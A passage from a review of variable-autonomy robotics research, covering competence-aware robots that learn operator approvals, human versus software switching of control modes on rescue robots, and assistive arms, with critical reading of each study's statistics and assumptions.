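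A second result is that the robot will never use a level the operator would not allow, as long as its initial profile includes no such level. Basich and colleagues call this "level-safety", but it does not prevent accidents. An operator who overestimates the robot might let it try to open a door that it then breaks. To exclude such cases, Basich and colleagues assume that the operator understands the robot well enough to stop any action it cannot do. The results therefore depend on Robinson's claim that operators are good judges of how much autonomy a robot should have, and are not evidence for it.

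The driving simulation tested how much the operator's consistency matters. A car drove 100 random trips on a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts. Three simulated operators gave the correct response 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the time. A fourth started at 60 per cent and improved by 10 points after each trip, to represent someone who misunderstands the car at first. With all four operators, the car ended up using the best level in every state it could reach. The operator with 80 per cent consistency, however, had to give about twice as many responses as those with 90 or 100.

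On one fixed route, fewer than 40 responses were enough to make the car much more efficient than one that always drove under supervision and planned without considering overrides. Part of the gain came from learning to avoid areas with many pedestrians, poor visibility or single-lane roads, such as the centre of Amherst, where the car would have needed too much help.

The fourth operator is an easy test of misunderstanding because their mistakes are random, so they average out, and because they become perfectly consistent after only four trips. Real misunderstandings can be consistent. For example, an operator who wrongly believes the robot will scratch glass doors might refuse every request to open one, and the robot would correctly learn that it always needs help with them.

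An operator's behaviour may also change over time, or a colleague may take over. In *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) give the system extra information about the context so that it can allow for these changes. They prove the same convergence guarantees for this version.

### When the operator judges by something the robot leaves out

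Suppose half the closed doors on a campus are light and half are heavy. The operator approves every request to open a light door and refuses every request to open a heavy one. But the robot's domain model records only whether a door is open or closed, so the operator's consistent answers look random.

More feedback will not help, because the estimated chance of approval stays near 50 per cent however many requests the robot makes. The operator also has good reason to refuse the robot more freedom with "closed doors", since that permission would cover the heavy ones. With the costs used earlier, the robot keeps asking, at an average cost of 8.5 per door. If its model included the size of the door, it could eventually open the light ones alone and leave the heavy ones to the operator, which would lower the average to 5.

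The convergence proof still holds in this case, but the best level the robot finds for a closed door is to ask every time.

There is some evidence that real operators cause this problem. Basich and colleagues analysed how two safety drivers overrode a prototype autonomous car by braking or accelerating. They calculated the correlation between each of three kinds of override and each of eleven features in the car's model. One feature had a correlation of −0.15 with the second kind of override for one driver and +0.26 for the other. Another feature had a correlation of about 0.38 with the first kind for both drivers.

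They conclude that no single feedback model fits everybody, and that even experts struggle to list in advance all the features people use. To support the second point, they say that no correlation was stronger than 0.4, but their table shows two that were, −0.41 and −0.55, both for the second driver. The second point still holds, because a correlation of −0.55 accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation. However, two drivers are too few to show how much people generally differ.

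An operator may override a robot for reasons that have nothing to do with the robot's abilities. Basich and colleagues describe a self-driving car waiting behind a parked truck until it is safe to pass. If other cars are queuing behind, the person inside may take over because they feel pressure to get moving, even though waiting is the right decision. A designer might well leave the queue out of the car's model because it does not affect whether the car can pass safely, but then the car cannot predict the override.

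### How the robot finds the missing feature

Designers could include everything the sensors can detect from the start, but each additional yes-or-no feature can double the number of states. Ten of them would multiply the number by 1,024. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, instead start with a small model and add features when the operator's feedback looks random:

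1. The robot looks for a situation in which it has had plenty of feedback, at least 30 instances in the experiments, but still cannot predict any one response with confidence.
2. It ranks the unused features by how strongly they correlate with the feedback in that situation.
3. It trains a new feedback model with the most promising feature, using 75 per cent of its past data, and tests the model on the rest.
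4. If the predictions improve enough, it adds the feature to its planning model and makes a new plan.

This takes no extra work from the operator, because the robot reuses responses it already has. Once the model includes door size, the 50 per cent approval rate for closed doors splits into 100 per cent for light doors and zero for heavy ones.

The simulated campus had doors of different sizes, colours and opening mechanisms, and crossings with different traffic and visibility. At first the robot considered only the traffic at a crossing and whether a door was open. The simulated operator also considered visibility, door size and whether the robot had to push or pull the door, but responded at random 5 per cent of the time. To make the task harder, Basich and colleagues made some irrelevant features correlate with relevant ones. In one building, a door's colour always indicated its size.

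When each delivery had a random start and destination, the robot that could add features eventually used the best level in nearly 100 per cent of states. The standard system improved by only a few percentage points. When the robot repeated one delivery, the standard system did not reach 40 per cent even in the states it visited, despite receiving over 100 more responses. But on the repeated route, the robot that could add features used only one crossing, so visibility never varied and the robot could not discover that it mattered.

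Basich and colleagues report that the robot added only features the operator used. This depends on enough variety, because the method relies on correlations. A robot that worked only in the building where colour matched size could not determine which of the two the operator cared about. It would predict the operator well there but make mistakes in the next building.

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues refined the method in *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* and ran 200 random deliveries. The robot found all four missing features, including the time of day. The operator cared about the number of pedestrians, which the robot could not measure, but the time of day was a good enough substitute.

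The share of states with the best level rose from about 93 to roughly 100 per cent. It started high because most of the campus has no obstacles, and the robot could already move freely there. The share among states the robot actually visited is more informative, and it was over 90 per cent by the end. The number of responses the robot needed had also begun to level off by the 200th delivery, whereas the standard system kept needing help at the same rate.

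Both papers give a cut-off for step 1 that cannot be right. They set a parameter δ to 0.95 and call a situation unpredictable if every response has a probability of at most 1 − δ, or 0.05. The probabilities of the four responses add up to 1, so they cannot all be that low. The intended cut-off was probably 95 per cent confidence.

The refined method was also tested on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a room with push doors and pull doors. The robot first took the shortest path and needed a person to open a pull door. After adding door type to its model, it went through a push door but then tried a nearby pull door, because it had not yet learned whether the type mattered or just that one door. The operator refused. The robot's final route was longer but used only push doors. This shows that the method can run on a real machine, but the test involved only one missing feature and a few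 doors.

A further theorem guarantees that the unpredictable situations will eventually disappear if the robot can sense every feature the operator uses. The guarantee fails if the operator responds to something the robot cannot detect, such as black ice on a pavement. The robot can still respect the operator's refusals without knowing the reason for them, which Basich and colleagues consider an advantage. It then stays off the ice but makes more requests on safe days.

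### Teaching the robot instead

Competence-aware systems treat the robot's abilities as fixed. The TurtleBot, for example, learned to avoid pull doors but not how to open them. VAP+ also treated abilities as fixed when it divided the disinfection task by cost. *Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams* (Vats, Kroemer and Likhachev, 2022) presents a planner, *Act, Delegate or Learn*, that also lets the robot learn new skills. For each task in a known sequence, the planner decides whether the robot should try it, leave it to a person, or ask the person for a lesson.

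In the experiments, an attempt by the robot costs 10, and a failed one costs another 100 because a person has to fix it. Having the person do the task costs 100. A lesson costs 200, which includes finishing the task. If the robot succeeds with probability p, an attempt costs 10 + (1 − p) × 100 on average, so trying costs less on average than delegating whenever p is above 0.1. The threshold is this low because fixing a failure costs no more than having the person do the task. It would be much higher for a robot that handled glass, because failures would cost more.

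A lesson is worthwhile only if the robot will use it again. Suppose one lesson would let the robot succeed at a task 90 per cent of the time, so that each later attempt costs 20 on average. If the task comes up twice, delegating it both times costs 200 and teaching costs 200 + 20 = 220, but if it comes up three times, delegating costs 300 and teaching costs 240.

The planner therefore has to predict which tasks a lesson will help with before anyone gives it. Vats and colleagues train a model that takes two tasks and estimates the chance that a skill learned on the first will work on the second. The training data come from a simplified simulation. For stacking Lego parts on a base plate, the simulation ignores physics and checks only whether a series of taps would cover the whole part. Vats and colleagues argue that this is enough because the planner uses the model to judge which tasks are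 similar, and the robot learns the actual movements from a person.

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of tasks, since every lesson changes what the robot can do later. Vats and colleagues rewrite the problem as a mixed-integer program and solve it in under a second.

They tested the planner on a real robot arm with ten sets of ten Lego tasks, and it had the lowest total cost of the four methods compared. A planner that could only act or delegate gave every task to the person, because the robot had no skills to begin with. A planner that considered only the immediate cost never asked for a lesson, because a failed attempt costs 110 and a lesson costs 200. The remaining method asked for a lesson whenever the robot's confidence was low, and it asked for too many because it ignored upcoming tasks.

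The advantage depends on how many skills the robot starts with. In a simulation with 20 block-insertion tasks, Act, Delegate or Learn did better than the alternatives when the robot started with few skills. When the robot had already learned eight, the simpler act-or-delegate planner did just as well, because both planners left almost everything to the robot.

Vats and colleagues assume that the person can do every task and is always available to help, and that a domain expert has set the costs correctly. The Lego experiment didn't test these assumptions. They had recorded five demonstrations of each task in advance and gave the robot one whenever it asked for a lesson, so nobody had to stop other work and nobody could get tired or refuse.

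### Proposals that a person may reject

A person may reject a robot's proposal because they have different goals or don't look as far ahead as the robot does. A competence-aware system represents this only as a probability of disapproval, which it learns from experience. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib instead model how the person evaluates the proposal and what they do after rejecting it.

Their work has a 2010 forerunner, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, which Mouaddib wrote with colleagues including Zilberstein, one of the creators of competence-aware systems. It combined a plan for the robot, a plan for the operator and a variable for the operator's attention. As in Fu and Topcu's later planner, the operator could take control only when fully attentive and might not respond to a request. The operator could also hand control back at any moment,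 and the robot would continue from there. The researchers tried this approach on a real Koala robot, which drove itself through open areas and asked for help in cluttered ones.

*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) includes the operator's engagement in the robot's planning. If the operator's attention is declining, the robot can ask for confirmation, delay or carry on alone, and the planner accounts for how each choice will affect the operator's engagement later. The framework avoids the heavy computation of modelling what the operator believes about the robot, what they think the robot believes, and so on.

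Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, divide each decision into three stages: one side proposes an action, the other evaluates it, and somebody carries out the result. The type of interaction determines what happens after the evaluation. If the person accepts the robot's proposal, the person carries it out in *advisory* mode and the robot does so in *authorisation* mode. In both modes, a person who rejects the proposal does what they think best, whereas a refusal in a competence-aware system leaves the robot where it was.

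The example for advisory mode has three bridges. Crossing each bridge gives an immediate reward, which is negative if the crossing is difficult, and then a chance of a later reward.

| Bridge | Immediate reward, person | Immediate reward, robot | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 10, with probability 0.8 |
| 2 | −15 | −40 | 150, with probability 0.99 |
| 3 | −15 | 20 | 112, with probability 0.9 |

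The person is short-sighted and multiplies later rewards by 0.2, while the robot multiplies them by 0.99. Left alone, the person chooses the first bridge, which they value at 15 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 16.6. The robot would choose the third, worth about 120. The best result comes from combining the robot's foresight with the person's ability to cross the second bridge at a lower cost:

−15 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 150 ≈ 132

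If the robot recommends the second bridge and the person accepts with probability ρ, the expected value is 132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ). This beats full autonomy only if ρ is above about 0.90. The formula values a rejection using the person's short-sighted discount and everything else using the robot's. Using the robot's discount throughout lowers the threshold to 0.89.

In this model, attention affects acceptance by changing how far ahead the person looks. With a discount of 0.2, the number by which they multiply later rewards, they value the second bridge at 14.7, just below the first. They would prefer the second at any discount above about 0.214, so a little more attention could change their mind.

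Shekhar and colleagues then put the bridges in a simulated grid, where crossing one is irreversible. As the operator's attention rose from very low to very high, the chance that they would accept advice to cross the second bridge rose from 47 to 86 per cent. The robot should recommend crossing when the operator is attentive, but suggest moving on when the operator is inattentive, because an inattentive operator would often reject the better bridge and be more likely to get into trouble while crossing it.

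The three-stage model is mainly a way of organising a plan. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the same behaviour. The advantage of the three-stage model is that a designer can change the rule for accepting proposals without rewriting the rest of the model. The researchers have not yet measured how much work this saves.

The model also assumes that the robot can observe the operator's attention and that the designer knows how attention affects acceptance. The experiments involved no real operators, so neither assumption has been tested. If the robot misjudges attention, it could make a much worse choice. In the bridge example, Shekhar and colleagues suppose that an attentive person accepts the robot's advice 95 per cent of the time and an inattentive one 20 per cent. A robot that mistakes an inattentive person for an attentive one expects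 its advice to be worth 126. The true value is about 40, a third of what the robot would have achieved by crossing the third bridge alone.

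## Remotely driven rescue robots and who should switch control

Unlike Shekhar and colleagues, researchers who work on robots for damaged buildings have run experiments with real operators. They ask whether the operator or the software should decide when to switch between manual driving and autonomous navigation.

When rescue robots are driven remotely, people and software both often do badly. Chiou and colleagues note that operators of the robots that searched under the rubble of the World Trade Center in 2001 made mistakes because of exhaustion, lack of sleep, dust and poor light. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, briefly trained workers drove inspection robots for many hours while wearing protective suits. The robots had some autonomous abilities, but nobody trusted these enough to use them.

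Manolis Chiou and Rustam Stolkin at the University of Birmingham and Nick Hawes at Oxford ran the main experiments, using robots with two levels of autonomy. In *teleoperation*, the operator drives with a joystick while watching a camera feed and a map. In *autonomy*, the operator clicks a place on the map, and the robot plans a path and drives there.

### Operators who could switch beat both single modes

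In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) had 24 people drive a simulated robot through a maze and back, and got usable data from 23. In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the laser scanner that autonomous navigation relied on. In another part, the operator had to say whether the two three-dimensional shapes on each of ten cards were identical or mirror images, and this task took priority over driving.

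Each participant did one run with the joystick only, one with autonomy only, and one under human-initiative control, in which they could switch between the two at any time by pressing a button. The order varied from person to person. The score is the time in seconds plus 10 for each collision, so lower is better.

| | Joystick only | Autonomy only | Operator switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 430 s | 484 s | 414 s |
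| Collisions | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Score | 454 | 490 | 419 |
| Reported workload | 48 | 35 | 41 |

Operators scored better when they could switch modes than when they had only one (p < 0.01; chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in a hundred times). The control mode accounted for 47 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between people (η² = 0.47). Slightly more than half of the improvement over the joystick came from avoiding collisions, which mostly happened when people tried to drive and do the cards at the same time.

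Like the people who set the slider on Robinson's Baxter, these operators made sensible choices, but the choice was fairly easy in this maze. The noise and the cards never overlapped, and everybody had practised with both, so a good strategy was to let the robot drive during the cards and take the joystick during the noise. A designer who knew the maze could have programmed the same rule. The experiment shows that switching control works better than not switching, but not whether a person or a program should do it.

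Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Human-initiative variable autonomy*, analysed how often people switched and which mode they preferred. From this work, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin identify three reasons for switching:

- Preference: people tend to go back to a mode they like, perhaps because they trust the software or enjoy being in control.
- Context: people switch before anything goes wrong, for example by taking the joystick as soon as noise appears on the map.
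- Falling performance: people switch because the robot is stuck or making slow progress.

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin based their automatic switcher on drops in performance because software can measure these more easily than context or preference.

### How the robot's switcher works

The switcher compares the robot's speed with the speed that an "expert" would achieve. The expert is a standard navigation planner with perfect conditions, which has the floor plan but no sensor noise and no unexpected obstacles. The process has four steps:

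1. The expert finds the shortest path from the robot's position to its goal and computes how fast the robot should be moving along it.
2. The switcher subtracts the robot's actual speed from this ideal speed to get the current error.
3. It averages the error over time, so that a brief slowdown has little effect.
4. A set of rules determines whether to change the level of autonomy.

If e is the current error and E the running average, the third step is

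Eₜ = 0.06 · eₜ + 0.94 · Eₜ₋₁

Suppose the robot stops because its operator is looking at the cards. The largest possible error is 0.1 metres per second, the most the robot's speed can change in one command. The running average rises from zero to 0.027 after five readings, 0.046 after ten and 0.071 after twenty.

The researchers first had the software switch whenever the average passed 0.07. They had chosen this threshold, and the weight of 0.06, by replaying the 2016 runs and finding the values that best reproduced when operators had switched. In a pilot test, however, the software switched far too often.

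They replaced the threshold with fuzzy logic, in which a measurement can belong partly to several categories. An average error of 0.07, for instance, counts as two-thirds "medium" and one-quarter "large". There are three rules:

- If the error is small or medium, do not switch.
- If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, switch.
- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, do not switch.

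The best-fitting rule applies, so a robot that is not reversing changes mode when the average error reaches about 0.074. The exception for reversing covers an operator backing out of a corner, which is the right thing to do even though it looks like very poor progress.

The switcher measures only how badly things are going at the moment and then changes to the other mode. Unlike Robinson's VAP+, it does not compare the operator with the robot. It assumes that whoever takes over can fix the problem and that the operator is willing to take or give up control.

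### A simulated comparison that software seemed to win

Seven months after the first experiment, 16 of the operators returned to the same simulated maze. Each did one run under robot-initiative control, in which only the switcher could change the mode, and one under mixed-initiative control, in which the operator could change it too. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin compared these runs with their earlier human-initiative runs.

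| | Human-initiative (earlier) | Mixed-initiative | Robot-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 418.5 s | 374.2 s | 392.3 s |
| Score | 424.8 | 378.0 | 400.4 |
| Time for the cards | 40.0 s | 34.5 s | 33.2 s |
| Reported workload | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Switches | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |

The control mode had a large effect on time (p < 0.01, η² = 0.56), and human-initiative control was slower than both alternatives (p < 0.01 for each). The number of collisions did not differ significantly between modes.

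All the human-initiative runs came first, so practice favoured the other two modes and may explain some of the software's apparent advantage. The software also made few of the switches under mixed-initiative control, averaging 1.3 out of 13.6, and it made none for four of the 16 people. To account for the whole saving of 44 seconds, each of its switches would have had to save about 34 seconds. That could happen if the robot would otherwise have stood idle through most of a set of cards, but it would have had to happen with nearly every switch the software made.

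The switcher might also have helped without doing anything, by letting people concentrate on the cards. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful".

The comparison between mixed- and robot-initiative control is more reliable, because people did both in the same round of the experiment with the same software, and the researchers balanced the order. When operators could switch control as well as the robot, they finished 18 seconds sooner (p < 0.01). This is the experiment's best evidence about human judgement, and it favours the operator, although the operators' workload was slightly higher (p = 0.05).

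The operators' judgement was far from perfect, though. People who switched often in the first experiment also switched often under mixed-initiative control seven months later (r = 0.85), which suggests a personal habit. The number of switches did not correlate with the score. Under mixed-initiative control, people who spent more of the run in autonomy had worse scores (r = 0.63). They may have relied on autonomy too much, or poor drivers may have needed it more.

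### Conflict for control on a real robot

For their second experiment, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin put a real robot in a corridor and offices at Birmingham's computer science school. Twelve volunteers, eight of whom had taken part before, drove it from another location. In each of three areas, they had to find a hazard sign and a victim, represented by a toy meerkat if alive or a teddy bear if dead. When they left each area, they marked their findings on a paper floor plan.

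Some difficulties were less controlled than those in the maze. A box not shown on the map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces caused errors in the laser scanner's readings, and weak Wi-Fi in one office delayed the picture and the commands. Everyone used all three control modes, again in varying order.

| | Joystick only | Human-initiative | Mixed-initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
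| Reported workload | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |

The control mode again affected the time (p < 0.01, η² = 0.40). Human-initiative control was 38 seconds faster than the joystick (p < 0.01). Mixed-initiative control fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either, so it is unclear whether adding the switcher increased the time. The switcher did not produce the large gain seen in the simulation.

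Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin blame *conflict for control*, in which the operator and the software keep overriding each other. If the goal is the centre of an office but the operator drives towards a hazard sign to read the letters, the expert still computes the ideal speed towards the centre. The error grows, and the switcher changes to autonomy, which drives the robot back towards the goal. The operator, still trying to read the sign, presses the button to take over again. The same thing happened to people who were carefully manoeuvring past the box.

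The number of switches fits this explanation. The software made 3.4 switches per run. If operators made their usual 9.1 switches and also reversed each software switch, the total would be 15.9, close to the actual 15.1. Runs with more software switches also took longer (r = 0.68, p < 0.05), although this could be partly because slow driving triggers the switcher.

The switcher worked as designed. The failure was in the operator model, which was built on the assumption that operators still wanted to reach the last goal they had clicked on. The exception for reversing covers only one of the good reasons operators had for making no progress.

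Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, gave the switcher more information. A webcam tracks the operator's head to estimate whether they are looking at the screen. Another program uses the robot's direction and its distance from possible destinations to estimate where the operator is going. New rules then take priority over the old ones:

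- If the operator looks away while the robot is driving itself, leave it in autonomy.
- If the operator looks away while the robot is moving under joystick control, switch to autonomy.
- If the operator is exploring a place of interest, leave them in control.

Thirteen people tried both the old and the new switcher in a simulated disaster site. By the experimenters' count, conflicts fell from 9.9 per run with the old switcher to 4.8 with the new one (p = 0.002), and the operators' own counts fell by about as much. Collisions fell from 1.2 to 0.2. The paper prints the p-value for collisions as 0.23, but the test statistic corresponds to about 0.023, which would be significant. The average time was 11 seconds shorter, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

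Conflicts still occurred about once a minute under the new rules. The experiment also had no human-initiative condition, so it shows that a better-informed switcher beats a cruder one, but not that it beats an operator acting alone.

Panagopoulos and colleagues also describe attempts to change how control passes between the operator and the software. In one, a handover proposed by one side goes ahead only if the other agrees. In another, the two negotiate, and each becomes more likely to give way as time passes. These schemes avoid sudden overrides but may take longer, which matters if the robot is about to hit something.

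Automatic switching does not have to cause this kind of conflict. In *LAMS* (2025), a language model changes which movements of a robot arm the joystick controls. People needed fewer manual switches than with a common fixed grouping of movements or with hand-written switching rules. A wrong switch is a nuisance, but the person still moves the arm.

### How much practice operators need

*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023; presented at a conference in 2019) examined how far practice had distorted the first comparison. One group of ten people used human-initiative control, and a separate group of ten used mixed-initiative control. Everyone had 20 to 25 minutes of training and had to complete an obstacle course without a collision before starting. They then repeated the same simulated rescue task five times.

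| | First run | Fifth run | Experienced operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-initiative | 290.8 s | 280.1 s | 273 s |
| Mixed-initiative | 291.5 s | 281.6 s | 272 s |

Both groups improved significantly (p < 0.05) but were still slower than the experienced operator, who was one of the experimenters. Their performance had not plateaued after about an hour and a quarter. In contrast to the brief sessions at Fukushima, Chiou, Talha and Stolkin recommend standardised training and, where possible, monitoring people's performance until it stops improving before the real task begins.

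The two control modes were equally fast. For the fifth run, the 95 per cent interval calculated from the spread of the results ranges from 4 seconds faster to 7 seconds slower with mixed-initiative control. An advantage near the 44 seconds of the earlier experiment is therefore very unlikely on this task. Chiou, Talha and Stolkin conclude that the earlier advantage was partly due to learning. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), which compares automated interventions on a two-armed robot, avoids this problem by dividing its 30 participants into three groups, so that nobody repeats a task under another condition.

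Practice also seems to change how people use the robot. Under mixed-initiative control, the software made an average of 1.3 switches in the first run and 0.6 in the fifth, although this drop could be chance. It made none for the experienced operator, who drove by joystick about 40 per cent of the time, compared with just over 20 per cent for the others by their fifth run. Beginners may have let the robot drive itself when they could have driven faster, or they may have judged correctly that they were not yet good enough with the joystick.

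The same 20 people answered questions about trust after each run. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) report that under mixed-initiative control, participants' confidence in their own ability rose from 3.75 to 4.5 out of 5, and their rating of how well they and the robot understood each other rose from 4.15 to 4.8. Those who rated understanding higher switched less (ρ = −0.66) and finished faster (ρ = −0.72). This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only ten people and can't show whether understanding made them faster or success made them feel that they understood.

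Experience also affects when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. In each of four missions, each person could intervene once by giving the robot a new point to drive to. Novices intervened significantly earlier than people with more experience, who were more willing to let the robot resolve the problem itself.

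The reported p-value of 0.006 overstates the certainty because the analysis treats each person's four missions as if they came from four different people. An early intervention is also not necessarily a mistake. Jiang and colleagues measure timing from when the robot has been stuck for 10 seconds, and somebody who sees the dead end coming has no reason to wait until then. Still, a novice who takes over from a robot that was about to free itself has chosen the autonomy level poorly.

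Operators have some idea of when their judgement is reliable. Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*, had people drive two simulated robots for six seconds each, choose the one that responded faster and rate their confidence. The researchers then paired people's answers by computer. When two people disagreed, following the more confident one gave better results than following whichever was more accurate overall (p < 0.0001).

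A switcher could use this by asking how sure the operator is before overriding them. But the result probably overstates how well operators in general would do, because Nguyen and colleagues excluded people who chose correctly less than 65 per cent of the time or almost always gave the same confidence rating. That left 80 of the 100 recruits. Choosing the more responsive robot is also simpler than choosing a level of autonomy during a rescue.

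### When software hands out the work

A rescue operator may switch a dozen times in six minutes. In a factory, someone can often decide who does what before the work starts. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, compared three ways of doing this in an assembly task, which Chiou and colleagues summarise:

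- A person assigns all the tasks.
- A person chooses their own tasks, and the software assigns the rest.
- The software assigns all the tasks.

Here the software outperformed people whether it made some or all of the assignments, and people preferred to let it decide.

This does not contradict the physical-robot trial, because the decisions are so different. Assigning assembly tasks is a scheduling problem. The software can have the whole list of jobs, how long each takes and which must come first, and it can compare far more schedules than a person can. The rescue switcher lacked the most important fact, that the operator now wanted to read a sign.

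In later work, published in 2017, Gombolay and colleagues found that people became less aware of what the rest of the team was doing as the robot took over more of the scheduling. That may not matter while the schedule holds, but someone who has lost track of the work is less able to notice that the schedule has gone wrong.

### Losing track of a robot that rarely needs help

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is usually the hardest part. The operator gets less practice because the machine does the routine work, and gets tired watching it for long periods. Operators of highly automated systems therefore need more training, even though they do less. Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness, later added that more reliable automation makes the problem worse,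 because people who see it succeed pay less attention and are less ready to take over when it fails.

If they are right, the claim that operators are good judges of autonomy weakens as robots improve. Banik and Hovakimyan's takeover rule shows how this might happen. With a saving of 6 and an effort of 2, a takeover is worth attempting if it succeeds at least a third of the time. An operator who has stopped following the task needs more effort to catch up and does a worse job afterwards. If the effort rises to 3 and the saving falls to 4, the required success rate rises to three-quarters. Banik and Hovakimyan also expect takeovers to become less likely, since a tired or trusting operator leaves the machine in control for longer.

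One reply is that variable autonomy differs from the arrangement Bainbridge criticised because the operator still does some of the routine work. Participants in the training study were still driving by joystick about 20% of the time in their fifth run, and the mixed-initiative group felt they understood the robot better over time. People also seem to keep watching a robot that is driving itself. In the 2016 experiment, they took 39.5 seconds to complete a set of cards while the robot was under autonomy-only control, compared with 33.2 seconds when they had no robot to look after.

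I would not put much weight on that reply yet.

The experiments lasted little more than an hour, which is too short for skills to fade. The operators also knew that noise and distractions were coming, so the element of surprise was missing, as Chiou, Talha and Stolkin acknowledge. Bainbridge and Endsley worried about an operator who has watched a machine work for months and then has seconds to understand why it has stopped.

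Another option is for the robot to signal when the operator should pay attention. *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming* describes a method by Conlon and colleagues in which the robot keeps checking how well its model of the world matches what is happening. When the match gets worse, the robot makes a fuller estimate of its chances of completing the task and reports it to the operator, who chooses the level of autonomy. This helps only with failures that the robot can detect. The rescue switcher had a good map of the office, so it would have had no problem to report while its operator was reading the hazard sign.

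### When the operator's judgement wins

Operators choose the control mode better than software does when the goal can change during the task or when they can see something the software's model leaves out. They need enough training to know what each mode does well and enough attention to act on that knowledge. The physical-robot trial mostly met these conditions, and the switching software added conflict without a measurable benefit.

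Software does better when the operator is busy, out of contact or new to the robot, or when the task is predictable enough for the designer to write down what matters. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), a two-armed robot performed best on three tasks in a calibrated laboratory when it followed fixed rules. It did next best when it shared the work with an operator, and it rarely succeeded under purely manual control. The order might be different on a building site where things are not where the plan puts them.

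An operator can also use the software's suggestions without letting it take control. Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020), in *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*, tested this with a two-armed robot and 12 experts, half with a background in bomb disposal and half from a team in a disaster-robot competition. The robot shows a plan for its next movement on the screen. The operator can approve the plan, or reject it and specify the movement themselves, and can return to the robot's suggestions later.

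This took about as long as controlling the arms directly, with fewer collisions, fewer repeated grasps and a lower workload. When the researchers removed the suggestions but kept the same screen, the task took longer and the operators' background affected how well they did, which it had not done with the suggestions. The robot's suggestions therefore made up for some of the operators' lack of experience, and operators could still reject a plan that did not suit their purpose.

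The weakness of this arrangement is that nothing happens until somebody approves it. A rescue robot that loses its radio link cannot wait for approval, and a robot that keeps rolling while its operator treats a casualty may hit a wall. The case for letting software take control is strongest in those moments. The head-tracking rules of Panagopoulos and colleagues come close to doing this by switching to autonomy when the driver looks away. The evidence so far favours leaving the switch to the operator while they are watching and driving somewhere on purpose.

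## Assistive arms whose users wanted a different kind of help

Designers of assistive robots can misjudge how a person wants to be helped, which is a more lasting preference than the momentary intention the rescue robot's software misread. An assistive arm is a robot arm, attached to a wheelchair or standing beside it, that lets someone with limited use of their own arms pick things up. Steering one is slow because the arm can move and turn in more directions than a joystick can command at once, so it seems natural to give users whatever help is fastest or takes the least effort. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Preserving Sense of Agency* that roboticists often assume an assistive robot should be fully autonomous.

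### Ten people with spinal cord injuries

Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, compared manual and autonomous control of an assistive arm. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues had reported the first results in 2010, in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*. The ten participants had injured their spinal cords an average of 17 years earlier. Most could not pick up any of the six test objects without help.

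The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. In the manual group, participants moved the gripper forward, back, sideways, up and down, and rotated it around three axes. In the autonomous group, they clicked on an object in the camera image, and the arm reached out and gripped it. Most participants used a trackball and a large switch, and one used speech. Both groups fetched everyday objects from a shelf at counter height and another near the floor, in weekly sessions of one to two hours for three weeks.

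Over the three weeks, the manual group became much faster and needed fewer commands, while the autonomous group's results became more consistent. By the end, the two groups took about the same time, but the autonomous group needed significantly less effort.

Everyone then rated how the arm affected their lives, on a scale from −3 to +3.

| | Competence | Adaptability | Self-esteem | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
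| Autonomous group | 1.97 | 2.13 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Manual group | 2.18 | 2.70 | 1.70 | 2.19 |

The ratings are too close to support Kim and colleagues' 2010 conclusion that users liked manual control better. The averages differ by 0.19, while individual averages in the autonomous group had a standard deviation of 0.67, so with about five people in each group the difference could easily be chance. The autonomous group also gave the higher rating for self-esteem.

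The study better supports the 2012 paper's weaker conclusion, that saving effort did not bring a matching rise in satisfaction. In interviews, people said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but also liked being in charge when they steered it themselves, which may explain the result. However, nobody tried both modes, so the participants could not compare them directly.

### How an arm blends two commands

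An arm does not have to be fully manual or fully autonomous. A common method of shared control is to *blend* the user's commands with the software's. If u_h is the velocity the user asks for and u_r is the velocity the software would choose, the arm moves at

u = (1 − α) · u_h + α · u_r

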